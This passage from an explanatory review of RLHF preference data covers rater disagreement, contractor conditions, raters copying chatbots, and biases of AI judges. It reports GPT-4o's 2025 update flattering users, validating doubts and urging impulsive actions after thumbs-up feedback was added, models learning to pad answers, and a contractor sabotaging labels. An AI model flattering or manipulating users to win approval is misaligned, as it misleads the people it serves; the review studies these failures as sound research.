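These features provided about two-thirds of the improvement over chance that an ordinary reward model achieved. They only correlate with raters' choices, so they don't show what raters had in mind. Raters in Community Alignment strongly disfavoured answers about sustainability, though three-quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read examples, they found that sustainability usually had little to do with the prompt. A reward model trained on these labels might still learn to penalize the subject where it is relevant. Similarly, raters who wanted a direct answer from Anthropic's model may have taught later models not to express uncertainty.

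The datasets also conflict with one another. Flippant jokes made answers more likely to win in Chatbot Arena and on Reddit but less likely in the Anthropic dataset. Developers often combine such datasets, so one reward model has to fit opposing preferences.

Many of the refusals that Arena voters disliked were appropriate responses to toxic requests, and the voters chose an unsafe answer instead. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 such pairs before training a reward model. This raised the model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%) without harming its other abilities. But the researchers achieved this large improvement by replacing the voters' judgement with their own, which is easy to defend for clearly dangerous requests but harder to defend for the sexual role-play that Arena voters also favoured.

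### Differences between people and countries

PRISM's participants, who came from 75 countries, liked answers that discussed controversial topics in a neutral tone but disliked answers that avoided the topics entirely. These are averages across all participants, so they could hide differences between countries.

A dataset can also miss differences in what raters prefer if the answers it offers them are too similar. Both PRISM and Community Alignment asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM collected answers from 21 models, and Movva and colleagues found that these differed mainly in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment instead had one model write four answers reflecting different values, and these differed more in content. If every answer to a question about family life takes a secular view, the ratings can't show whether some raters would have preferred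 a religious one, even if the raters come from 75 countries.

Community Alignment also has enough labels from each person to reveal individual differences. Its raters generally disliked paragraphs where an answer could have used a list, but the researchers estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. Preferences also varied with raters' country, gender and politics. Carelessness is unlikely to explain differences like these, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal characteristics, including demographic ones, barely predicted which raters were inconsistent in PRISM and PluriHarms.

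### What majority voting does to each cause

Developers often collect several labels for a pair of responses, keep the majority's choice and discard the rest. This filters out careless mistakes well if they are independent, but raters rushed by low pay or tight deadlines may all take the same shortcuts.

Majority voting doesn't clarify unclear instructions. Suppose 60% of raters think "helpful" means informative and 40% think it means supportive, and the two meanings favour different answers. A majority of three raters drawn at random will choose the informative answer 65% of the time and the supportive one 35% of the time. The labels will then switch between two standards from one pair to the next, and the reward model's training data won't show which standard was used. A larger panel would apply the more common interpretation more consistently, but that might not be the one the developer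 intended. Rewriting the instructions after a small trial, as Kraus and Kroll recommend, would be better.

When a prompt is ambiguous, the majority preference reflects the interpretation that most raters guessed. This may be a reasonable default, but it hides the option of asking what the user meant. Raters don't necessarily reward clarifying questions either. In the Anthropic dataset, answers that gave direct advice instead of asking one were 7 percentage points more likely to win.

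When values or tastes differ, adding raters makes majority voting less representative. If 60% of people prefer one answer, 60% of individual labels will favour it. The majority of three raters will favour it 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 raters about 98% of the time. The larger panel almost always identifies the most common opinion, but its majority vote removes nearly all evidence that 40% of people disagree, and any sign of how strongly they feel.

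Keeping every label preserves that evidence, but it isn't enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority choices and others on all the individual labels. Both kinds predicted similar gaps between the answers' scores whether raters had agreed or disagreed. The researchers were better able to predict which pairs would divide people with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, much like the one Siththaranjan and colleagues used to detect conflicting preferences.

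Such a model can show that people disagree, but not whether they were careless, confused or held different values. To distinguish these causes, developers need to know which labels came from the same person. Kirk and colleagues recommend storing an anonymous rater identifier with each label, along with some background information where privacy allows.

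## Reports from annotation work and from users' feedback

Preference datasets rarely record how much time raters had, what they earned or whether they did the judging themselves. Outsiders learn these details from leaked documents, interviews, surveys of workers and the companies' own accounts. These sources can establish that a practice occurs, but few can show how often.

### How contractors produce labels

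AI developers often hire raters through other companies, such as Scale AI, GlobalLogic, Telus and Mercor. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, rate the replies and write criticisms of them. Leaked documents show that the contractors' aims include making ChatGPT less sycophantic and stopping it from presenting itself as a person. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

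The most detailed figures on working conditions come from AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. AWU-CWA is a union of workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour. Only 14% of respondents said their employer's standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, and 46% said that at least several times a week they got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

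About 69% of respondents had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of these said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One former worker for Outlier, a platform that hires people to train AI models, described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, workers who didn't finish a task within a set time received nothing. This gives people a strong reason to submit some judgement before the timer runs out, even if they haven't finished reading.

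These percentages describe only the people who answered. The union and TechEquity recruited them through social media and worker networks, and people with grievances were probably more likely to respond. The sample also included search raters and content moderators, who may never have compared two answers from an assistant. But AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports similar complaints and describes companies pushing wages down to the minimum. Its researchers contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed over 50, nearly all of whom helped to train language models.

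Instructions sometimes limit how careful a rater can be. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which relays a 2023 Bloomberg investigation, quotes guidelines for judging answers from Bard, Google's assistant at the time. Raters could rely on their current knowledge or a "quick web search" and did not need to do a "rigorous fact check". One training example concerned the dose of a blood pressure drug. Any rater on the project could have approved a confident but wrong dose after a quick search and still have followed the rules. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters to skip answers that needed expertise they lacked, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

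### When one worker reviews another

Companies commonly have some contractors check the work of others. This can catch carelessness, but it can also replace a rater's opinion with a reviewer's. The former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the projects were "subjective but they like to say it is objective". The worker, a business expert, had been marked down by a reviewer who wasn't one. The worker could appeal, but managers often advised workers to raise their average by completing more tasks instead.

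That is one person's account of a dispute, and the reviewer may have been right, but the incentive it describes would exist wherever a rater's income depends on a reviewer's approval. Raters will learn to choose what they expect the reviewer to choose, and agreement will rise whether or not the labels get better. Another worker in the survey had to reach 97% accuracy using guidelines that didn't cover many of the answers. That target might be reasonable for factual tasks, but for comparisons like those of Stiennon and colleagues, whose researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, nobody could reach it without learning to predict the reviewer.

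Reviewers also have to deal with people who don't do the work. Futurism, relaying internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, describes a Scale AI programme that was supposed to supply Google with experts but was flooded with "spam" by contributors between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and GPT-generated text. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible spreadsheets in which the company had labelled individual workers "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". These documents are better evidence than a worker's recollection because the company made them for its own use, but they don't show how much of the bad work reached a model.

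The person who passed the screening test may not be the one doing the rating. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a black market in accounts for Outlier, Prolific and similar platforms, where people in low-wage countries can buy access to European rates of pay. A buyer may be a good rater, but a developer who paid for German opinions could unknowingly be training on the opinions of people in another country.

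### Raters who use AI, and one who chose the worst answer

A week after the first article, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* on contractors who had lost their jobs for handing their work to a language model. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people, according to an internal document. All three said reviewers may not use AI, and two said employers had dismissed people for using it. One admitted using it and shared what they said was their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said its contracts prohibit the practice and it immediately removes anyone it catches.

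Another internal document contains rules for reviewers. They must not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools "are not reliable". They should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue", looking for signs such as repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. They must not tell raters what made them suspicious.

Most of these signs appear only in writing. A reviewer may notice when a contractor pastes in an AI-written critique, but has almost nothing to notice when a contractor asks a chatbot which answer is better and then selects it. We may therefore learn little about copied choices from the dismissals Cox describes.

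When raters copy a chatbot's choices, human feedback becomes AI feedback without the developer's knowledge, and the developer can't tell which model made the choices or what instructions it received. If many raters use the same chatbot, their labels will also share its bias. Suppose raters have no preference between longer and shorter answers of equal quality, but one label in five comes from a chatbot that picks the longer answer 75% of the time. The longer answer will then win 55% of comparisons. The WebGPT labels favour longer answers by about this much, and Singhal and colleagues' assistant learned from them to more than double the length of its answers.

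Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies but whom the article doesn't connect to OpenAI. This person said they either chose answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training, but doubted that it made much difference with hundreds of other people rating.

Raters who deliberately reverse their choices lower the better answer's win rate twice as much as raters who choose at random. If honest raters pick the better of two answers 80% of the time and a tenth of the workforce chooses at random, the better answer will win 77% of comparisons. If that tenth reverses its honest choices instead, the better answer will win 74%. A single saboteur among hundreds would hardly affect the results, but in a dataset like Anthropic's early one, where 20 people supplied 80% of the labels, one could have spoiled about 4% of them. Saboteurs should be fairly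 easy to find if several people judge each pair, because they will disagree with honest raters most of the time. Most people who guess will be harder to distinguish from raters with unusual tastes.

These reports all come from four anonymous people and some leaked documents. They are good evidence that some raters use AI and that at least one says they have sabotaged their own work. One contractor told Cox that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but that is an impression, and it leaves out everyone who wasn't caught.

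### Estimating and detecting AI use

The best-known estimate of how many crowd workers use AI comes from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar to summarize the abstract of a medical paper. They trained a program to tell ChatGPT's summaries from summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed, then ran it on 46 new ones by 44 workers. It classified 21 (46%) as AI-generated, or 15 (33%) when the researchers required near certainty. Keystroke records showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the program correctly classified all five as human.

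The sample was only 46 summaries, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 20% to 61%. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up on the platform Prolific, found that about a third of 168 workers used AI for the same task. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the rate fell from 28% to 16% when the researchers directly asked people not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image that they couldn't copy. Workers' own reports were unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 whose work showed the clearest signs of AI use admitted it.

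Neither figure can be applied directly to preference labels, where the rate could be lower or higher. Summarizing a medical abstract takes a person several minutes and a chatbot a few seconds, so the temptation to use a chatbot is unusually strong. Someone who wants to avoid comparing two answers can just click one, which is quicker than consulting a chatbot. But many contractors must now also justify their choice in writing, AI tools are far better and more convenient than in 2023, and a copied choice is harder to detect than a copied summary. Veselovsky and colleagues called it unclear whether their result would hold for tasks less suited to AI.

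Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a way to look for choices copied from a language model when nobody knows the correct answers. The developer first has a language model judge the same pairs as the raters, then considers, for example, only the pairs on which the model chose A. Honest raters will still tend to agree on which of these pairs should have gone to B. Choices copied from the model add little information beyond its verdict, so they will match another rater's choices on the same pair hardly more often than on two unrelated pairs. The method scores each rater on the difference between these two rates of agreement.

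The researchers tested the scoring method on 10,461 judgements in which people recruited through Prolific compared AI answers. They replaced some of the raters with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, chose at random or nearly always gave the most common response. On average, a real rater scored higher than a simulated cheater 85% of the time, compared with 65–70% for older methods and 50% for guessing. The method can work even when a model checks only some of the pairs.

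Those cheaters were probably simpler than real ones, since the copiers copied every answer. The method also works best when the developer uses the same model as the cheaters, which in practice the developer has to guess. Some real raters scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they were cheating themselves or had difficult pairs. A low score is therefore weak grounds for dismissing someone, though it does justify checking their work more closely.

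The scores are also a flawed measure of quality, because the method rewards whatever raters have in common beyond the model's verdict, which could be a bias. If confident wording impresses people but doesn't affect the model's verdict, raters who fall for it will get good scores. A careful rater whose tastes nobody shares will score badly.

### Could stress change what raters prefer?

Raters who do their own work may still judge differently when they are exhausted or distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged strain may lead raters to favour answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation and put off practical advice. If raters at the same company work under the same conditions, many could shift their judgements in the same direction.

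The paper illustrates how a small shift could survive training. It assumes that strain affects 20% of labels and, on those labels, makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. The paper states that both figures are invented. Across all labels, the validating answer's chance of being chosen rises by 3 points, from 50% to 53% for an evenly matched pair, which is a score gap of 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry formula. By the same calculation as for sycophancy, an assistant that would otherwise have validated users half the time could do so 65% of the time at β = 5.

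Nobody has shown that the effect exists. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk rely on reports of psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, and acknowledge that direct evidence about preference raters is limited. In the union survey, 62% of respondents had no mental health support from their employer, but the survey didn't measure whether distress changed anyone's judgements. Stressed raters might just as well become impatient with sympathetic answers, or more careless.

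The paper proposes an audit in which researchers would give assistants 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings. If the hypothesis is right, validation will be concentrated in answers to distressed users, whereas general training for warmth would raise it everywhere. But a company might deliberately train its assistant to comfort distressed people, so that pattern alone wouldn't show that the raters caused it. The proposed pilot would use three versions of Tulu 3, an open model. GPT-4o judged the newly generated answer pairs used in Tulu 3's preference training, so the pilot can test the measurements but not the effect of stress on people.

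A direct test would track whether individual raters' preferences change as they see more distressing material. The companies that hold such records haven't published them. Another test, which the paper suggests, would randomly assign people to judge the same pairs under calm or stressful conditions, though the paper warns that such experiments would need ethical review.

### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

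Users give feedback for free, and in much larger quantities than contractors do. They also know what they wanted when they wrote the prompt. In April 2025, OpenAI gave user feedback a larger role in training GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The updated model flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on "short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a fuller account and acknowledged that the model had gone beyond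 flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

According to the second account, OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

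Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, though none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. An A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model, also went well. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over this vague unease and released the model. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

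The A/B test was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward signal, it relied largely on whether users liked the answers. A model trained to please users will tend to do well when users judge it. Replacing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with rankings would probably not have helped. OpenAI's A/B tests normally include side-by-side comparisons as well as thumbs ratings, and in Chatbot Arena votes, which are all comparisons, people favoured agreement even with invalid moral and personal claims.

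OpenAI's account is credible about the order of events and the decision to overrule the testers, because it is first-hand and the company admits a mistake. It is weaker evidence about causes, because the company called its explanation an "early assessment", published no weights for the reward signals, and didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs data to see whether the flattery disappeared. The thumbs ratings may have been the main cause or only one of several.

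The testers' role is also easy to exaggerate in hindsight. Experts who try a new model probably often find something slightly off, and OpenAI doesn't say how many such warnings were false alarms. Still, it promised to block future releases based on such judgements even when the A/B results look good, and to test specifically for sycophancy. The contractors in Cox's first article mark down ChatGPT's replies for sycophancy. OpenAI chose that standard, and some of the users whose conversations the contractors read would presumably reject it.

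## Tests of AI judges against human raters

Human labels have many problems, but AI labels aren't necessarily better. Before training on AI labels, a developer can have people and an AI judge compare the same answers, then count how often the judge agrees with the people. Because people also disagree with each other, researchers usually compare that rate with how often people agree with one another.

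### How often AI judges agree with people

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early test. Six models answered the 80 two-part questions in MT-Bench. 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

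A judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other if it usually picks what most people prefer. If 90% of people prefer A to B, two random people will agree 82% of the time, but a judge that always chooses A will agree with a random person 90% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a judge that always matched the majority would have scored about 89% in Zheng and colleagues' test, and GPT-4 came close to this limit.

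The test was fairly easy, however. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant. GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time when one model was much better than the other, but only about 70% of the time when the two were close. Leaving out ties also removed about a third of the comparisons, presumably including many of the hardest. Developers who sample both answers from one assistant can expect agreement closer to 70%.

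A more basic problem is that raters and an AI judge can agree because they share a bias, not because they judge well. Suppose each picks the better answer 70% of the time when both answers are the same length. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree 58% of the time. Now suppose the worse answer is much longer, and each picks the longer one 90% of the time. Agreement rises to 82%, although each is right only 10% of the time. If a developer then corrected the judge's bias, so that it picked the better answer 90% of the time, its agreement with raters would fall to 18%.

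### Tests with checkable answers

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using questions whose answers a program can check. The researchers had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times, kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This produced 350 pairs covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Because one model wrote both answers, they differed little in style, so a judge had to find the mistake. The researchers showed each judge every pair in both orders and counted a verdict as wrong if it reversed when the order changed.

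GPT-4o judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. Tan and colleagues describe this as only slightly better than guessing, which slightly understates the result, because a judge had to be right with each pair shown in both orders and coin flips would score only 25%. The researchers had also chosen the questions because GPT-4o struggled with them. Models have become much better at mathematics and programming since 2024, so current judges would presumably do far better.

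*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. In most of its 1,865 tasks, the judge must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows percentage scores from 2025 for the best reward model and for two general-purpose models acting as judges.

| Skill | Skywork-Reward-V2 (reward model) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
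|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Checking precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Relevance to the question | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Treating equally correct answers alike | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

The judges did worst at checking instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", a task a simple program can do perfectly. Their strengths also differed a good deal, so the averages are a poor guide to how a judge will do on a particular kind of prompt.

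Some labels in RewardBench 2 are more trustworthy than others. Programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions, and the researchers checked every mathematics problem by hand. For factual errors, however, two AI models labelled the answers as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers kept the answers on which the models agreed, then spot-checked examples. If both models made the same mistake, a judge that also made it would be marked correct.

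### Deciding whether an AI judge can replace a rater

A developer can't tell from an agreement rate of 66% whether to use the judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. (An annotator is anyone who labels data, including a rater.) The procedure needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items they have labelled.

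1. Set one rater aside. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining raters gave the same label as that rater, and what share gave the same label as the AI judge.
2. Award the item to whichever of the two matched more of the remaining raters. If they did equally well, award it to both.
3. Calculate the share of items awarded to the judge, ρ(judge), and the share awarded to the rater, ρ(rater). The judge beats the rater if a statistical test shows that ρ(judge) > ρ(rater) − ε. Here ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost, which Calderon and colleagues set at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
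4. Repeat this for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

For example, suppose three raters choose A, A and B, and the AI judge chooses A. When the rater who chose B is set aside, the judge agrees with both remaining raters and the excluded rater agrees with neither, so the item counts for the judge. When a rater who chose A is set aside, that rater and the judge each agree with one of the remaining two, so the item counts for both.

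Because the allowance is generous, a judge with a share of 75% can beat an expert with a share of 90% if there are enough items. Passing therefore means that the judge is good enough for the price, though it may still be worse than the person it replaces.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some version of the instructions. The exception was MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had earlier agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other. Calderon and colleagues used only 120 of the MT-Bench comparisons, with about two experts for each, so there was usually just one other expert to match. A good judge could fail with so little data, so the two results don't quite contradict each other.

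The test also has the main weakness of agreement rates. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for choices like these, the ideal judge under the test always gives the raters' majority label, so it chooses padded answers if most of the raters do.

A larger team that includes all three researchers has since developed a version of the test for datasets in which different people label different items, as is common with preference labels. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI judge's, and checks whether disagreement rises by more than 10%. In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, the AI judges passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 47% when each judge used the instructions that suited it best. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

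On the preference dataset MultiPref, agreement among the human raters was 0.28, on a scale similar to kappa. Replacing one rater in three with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.33, while replacing one in three with GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. The choice of judge affects how well AI labels agree with human ones, even among strong recent models.

Omar and colleagues checked their test on labelled photographs, where the correct answers were known. Of the nine combinations of judge and instructions that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but people have little reason to share a bias about what a photograph shows. The researchers acknowledge that the test can't detect errors a judge shares with the raters. They also advise against using it when human agreement is below 0.2, because in their simulations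 a judge that answered at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1.

### Order of presentation

Researchers can measure some biases without human labels by changing something irrelevant, such as the order of the two answers, and checking whether the verdict changes. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of similar quality, and showed each pair to three AI judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and an early version of Claude in 24%. When the verdict changed, the judges mostly favoured whichever answer came first. The researchers suspected that this came from the training data or from the way language models process text from left to right, but they didn't test either explanation.

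*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five newer AI judges on pairs of identical answers and found almost no position bias. None scored above 0.04 on a scale where 0 means no preference for either position and 1 means always choosing the first answer. The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 also always declared a tie between identical answers, but they still showed position bias when the answers were merely similar.

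Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested AI judges on pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. They showed the judges the preferred answer first, then moved it to second place. Moving it reversed between 8% and 10% of the correct verdicts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, 25% of those by Kimi K2, and 46% of those by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Some of these verdicts might have changed even in the same order, because judges aren't perfectly consistent, but order evidently matters for some judges.

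The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. In Soumik's tests on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, this raised all five judges' agreement with people, by between 0.7 and 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing, it lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and 11.1 points, because LLMBar has no ties and every tie counted as a mistake. A developer collecting training labels could discard the tied pairs, which would lose some data but not make the remaining labels worse.

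Better instructions also reduce the problem. When Soumik had Claude Sonnet 4 judge pairs of answers in both orders with a minimal prompt, 32.8% of pairs ended as ties. That fell to 12.5% when the prompt also asked the model to reason step by step and score each answer against a rubric.

### Length and formatting

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias by adding a reworded copy of the list to each of 23 answers that contained one. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

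Soumik's results show that judges still differ. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no new facts. In other pairs, both answers had the same content, but one was plain prose and the other used formatting such as headings and lists. The table gives the share of cases in which the judge preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter or plain one.

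| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Soumik concludes that Claude is biased towards short answers, the opposite of Llama and the Gemini models. But Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance. The judges still clearly differ, so a length correction that suits Llama would be wrong for Claude. None of the judges ignored content. When Soumik paired a complete answer with a copy cut off partway, they preferred the complete one 88–100% of the time.

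It is harder to say whether the preference for formatting is a bias. Every AI judge except GPT-4o chose the formatted version 73–97% of the time, while two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose it 57% of the time. Two people are too few to settle the question, and in the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people preferred lists to prose in nearly nine out of ten pairs, which would put most of these AI judges close to human preferences.

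Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced Claude's preference for formatting from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. It also raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. One answer in each LLMBar pair is clearly better, so this gain in accuracy is stronger evidence of improvement than higher agreement with people would be. None of the methods Soumik tried reduced length bias in all the judges.

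Zhou and colleagues tested AI judges for 12 biases, including length, confident wording, citations and flattery. For most of the biases, an AI model rewrote each pair of answers so that the worse answer had the attractive feature and the better one lacked it. The share of a judge's correct verdicts that then became wrong ranged from 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42% for Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging. Two reward models each judged about 83% of the original pairs correctly, but the changes reversed 11% of one model's correct verdicts and 23% of the other's.

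These rates make the best judges look worse than they are, because some verdicts also changed from wrong to right. Claude lost 384 correct verdicts but gained 291, so its accuracy fell only from 84% to 82%. GPT-3.5 lost 1,087 and gained 118, and its accuracy fell from 69% to 48%.

### Self-preference and preference leakage

AI judges may also favour their own writing. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and an early version of Claude showed a 25% difference when it judged its own answers. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was a bias, partly because they had little data.

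Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant. Twenty models answered the same 100 prompts, and two others, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often each model chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted how often it chose an arbitrary answer both times when neither was its own.

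Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with 43% for an arbitrary answer, a self-preference of 31 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a self-preference of 23 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured others' answers, choosing its own 19% of the time and an arbitrary one 42% of the time. More capable models were not consistently fairer.

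Yang and colleagues intended the subtraction to remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, but it can't do this completely. A model that prefers long answers and also writes them will choose its own answers more often than arbitrary ones, even if it doesn't favour them for being its own. The results also depend on GPT-5 and Gemini to decide which answers are equal. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, three human experts' judgements of which answers were equal matched the AI scores about 80% of the time.

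To reduce self-preference, the researchers had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models that had a lot of it. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose self-preference fell by 70%. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made self-preference slightly worse, although it had reduced the preference for formatting in Soumik's tests.

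Self-preference matters less when a developer samples both answers from the same assistant. If the judge is that assistant, its bias towards its own writing raises both scores equally and cancels out, much as a rater's leniency does. Tan and colleagues used one model to write all the answers in JudgeBench partly for this reason. The bias is more serious when a dataset mixes answers from many models or when developers use a judge to rank competing assistants.

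A related problem is preference leakage, in which a judge favours a model related to it, such as an assistant trained on the judge's answers or one from the same model family. Such an assistant will have picked up some of the judge's habits, and the judge may reward them. Even when both answers come from one assistant, the judge may prefer the answer that reads more like its own.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Yang and colleagues couldn't separate a model's preference for its own answers from a preference for answers from related models. Developers can guard against both by using a judge from an unrelated family, at least for the final evaluation. But Malik and colleagues found that RLHF can work much worse when the reward model and the assistant come from different lineages, so developers also have a reason to keep those two related.

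### Are people noisy and AI judges biased?

*Synthetic Data*, the publisher Manning's summary of a chapter in Lambert's book, gives the rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. If this is right, a larger dataset will average out people's errors but not an AI judge's.

Human labels are noisy, since raters often disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier choices. Yagubyan's repeated trials showed that AI judges are noisy too, but their noise is much easier to remove because a developer can run an AI judge ten times for very little money.

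The claim that human labels have low bias is much weaker. Crowdworkers overlooked most of the factual errors in assertive answers, and Chatbot Arena voters favoured answers that agreed with users' invalid moral claims. Ziegler and colleagues' raters rewarded copying so reliably that the models learned mostly to copy. More labels from the same people would not have corrected these biases.

Biases that raters don't share partly cancel out in a large dataset. If one rater loves lists and another hates them, their combined preferences act more like noise than bias. A single AI judge applies the same biases to every pair. Suppose each human rater is right 70% of the time and an AI judge is right 80% of the time. If the raters' mistakes are independent, the majority of three will be right 78% of the time, and the majority of five 84%. Asking the AI judge five times won't help if it repeats its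 mistakes. Real raters share some of their mistakes, so adding more raters helps less than these figures suggest.

### Why AI judges are not independent witnesses

Agreement between AI judges and human raters is weaker evidence that both are right than it would be if they were independent. Zheng and colleagues expected models like GPT-4 to match human preferences because RLHF had already trained them to do so. If a judge learned from raters to prefer confident answers, its agreement with them about those answers does not show that the raters were right. Calderon and colleagues add that MT-Bench is public, so some judges may have seen it in training.

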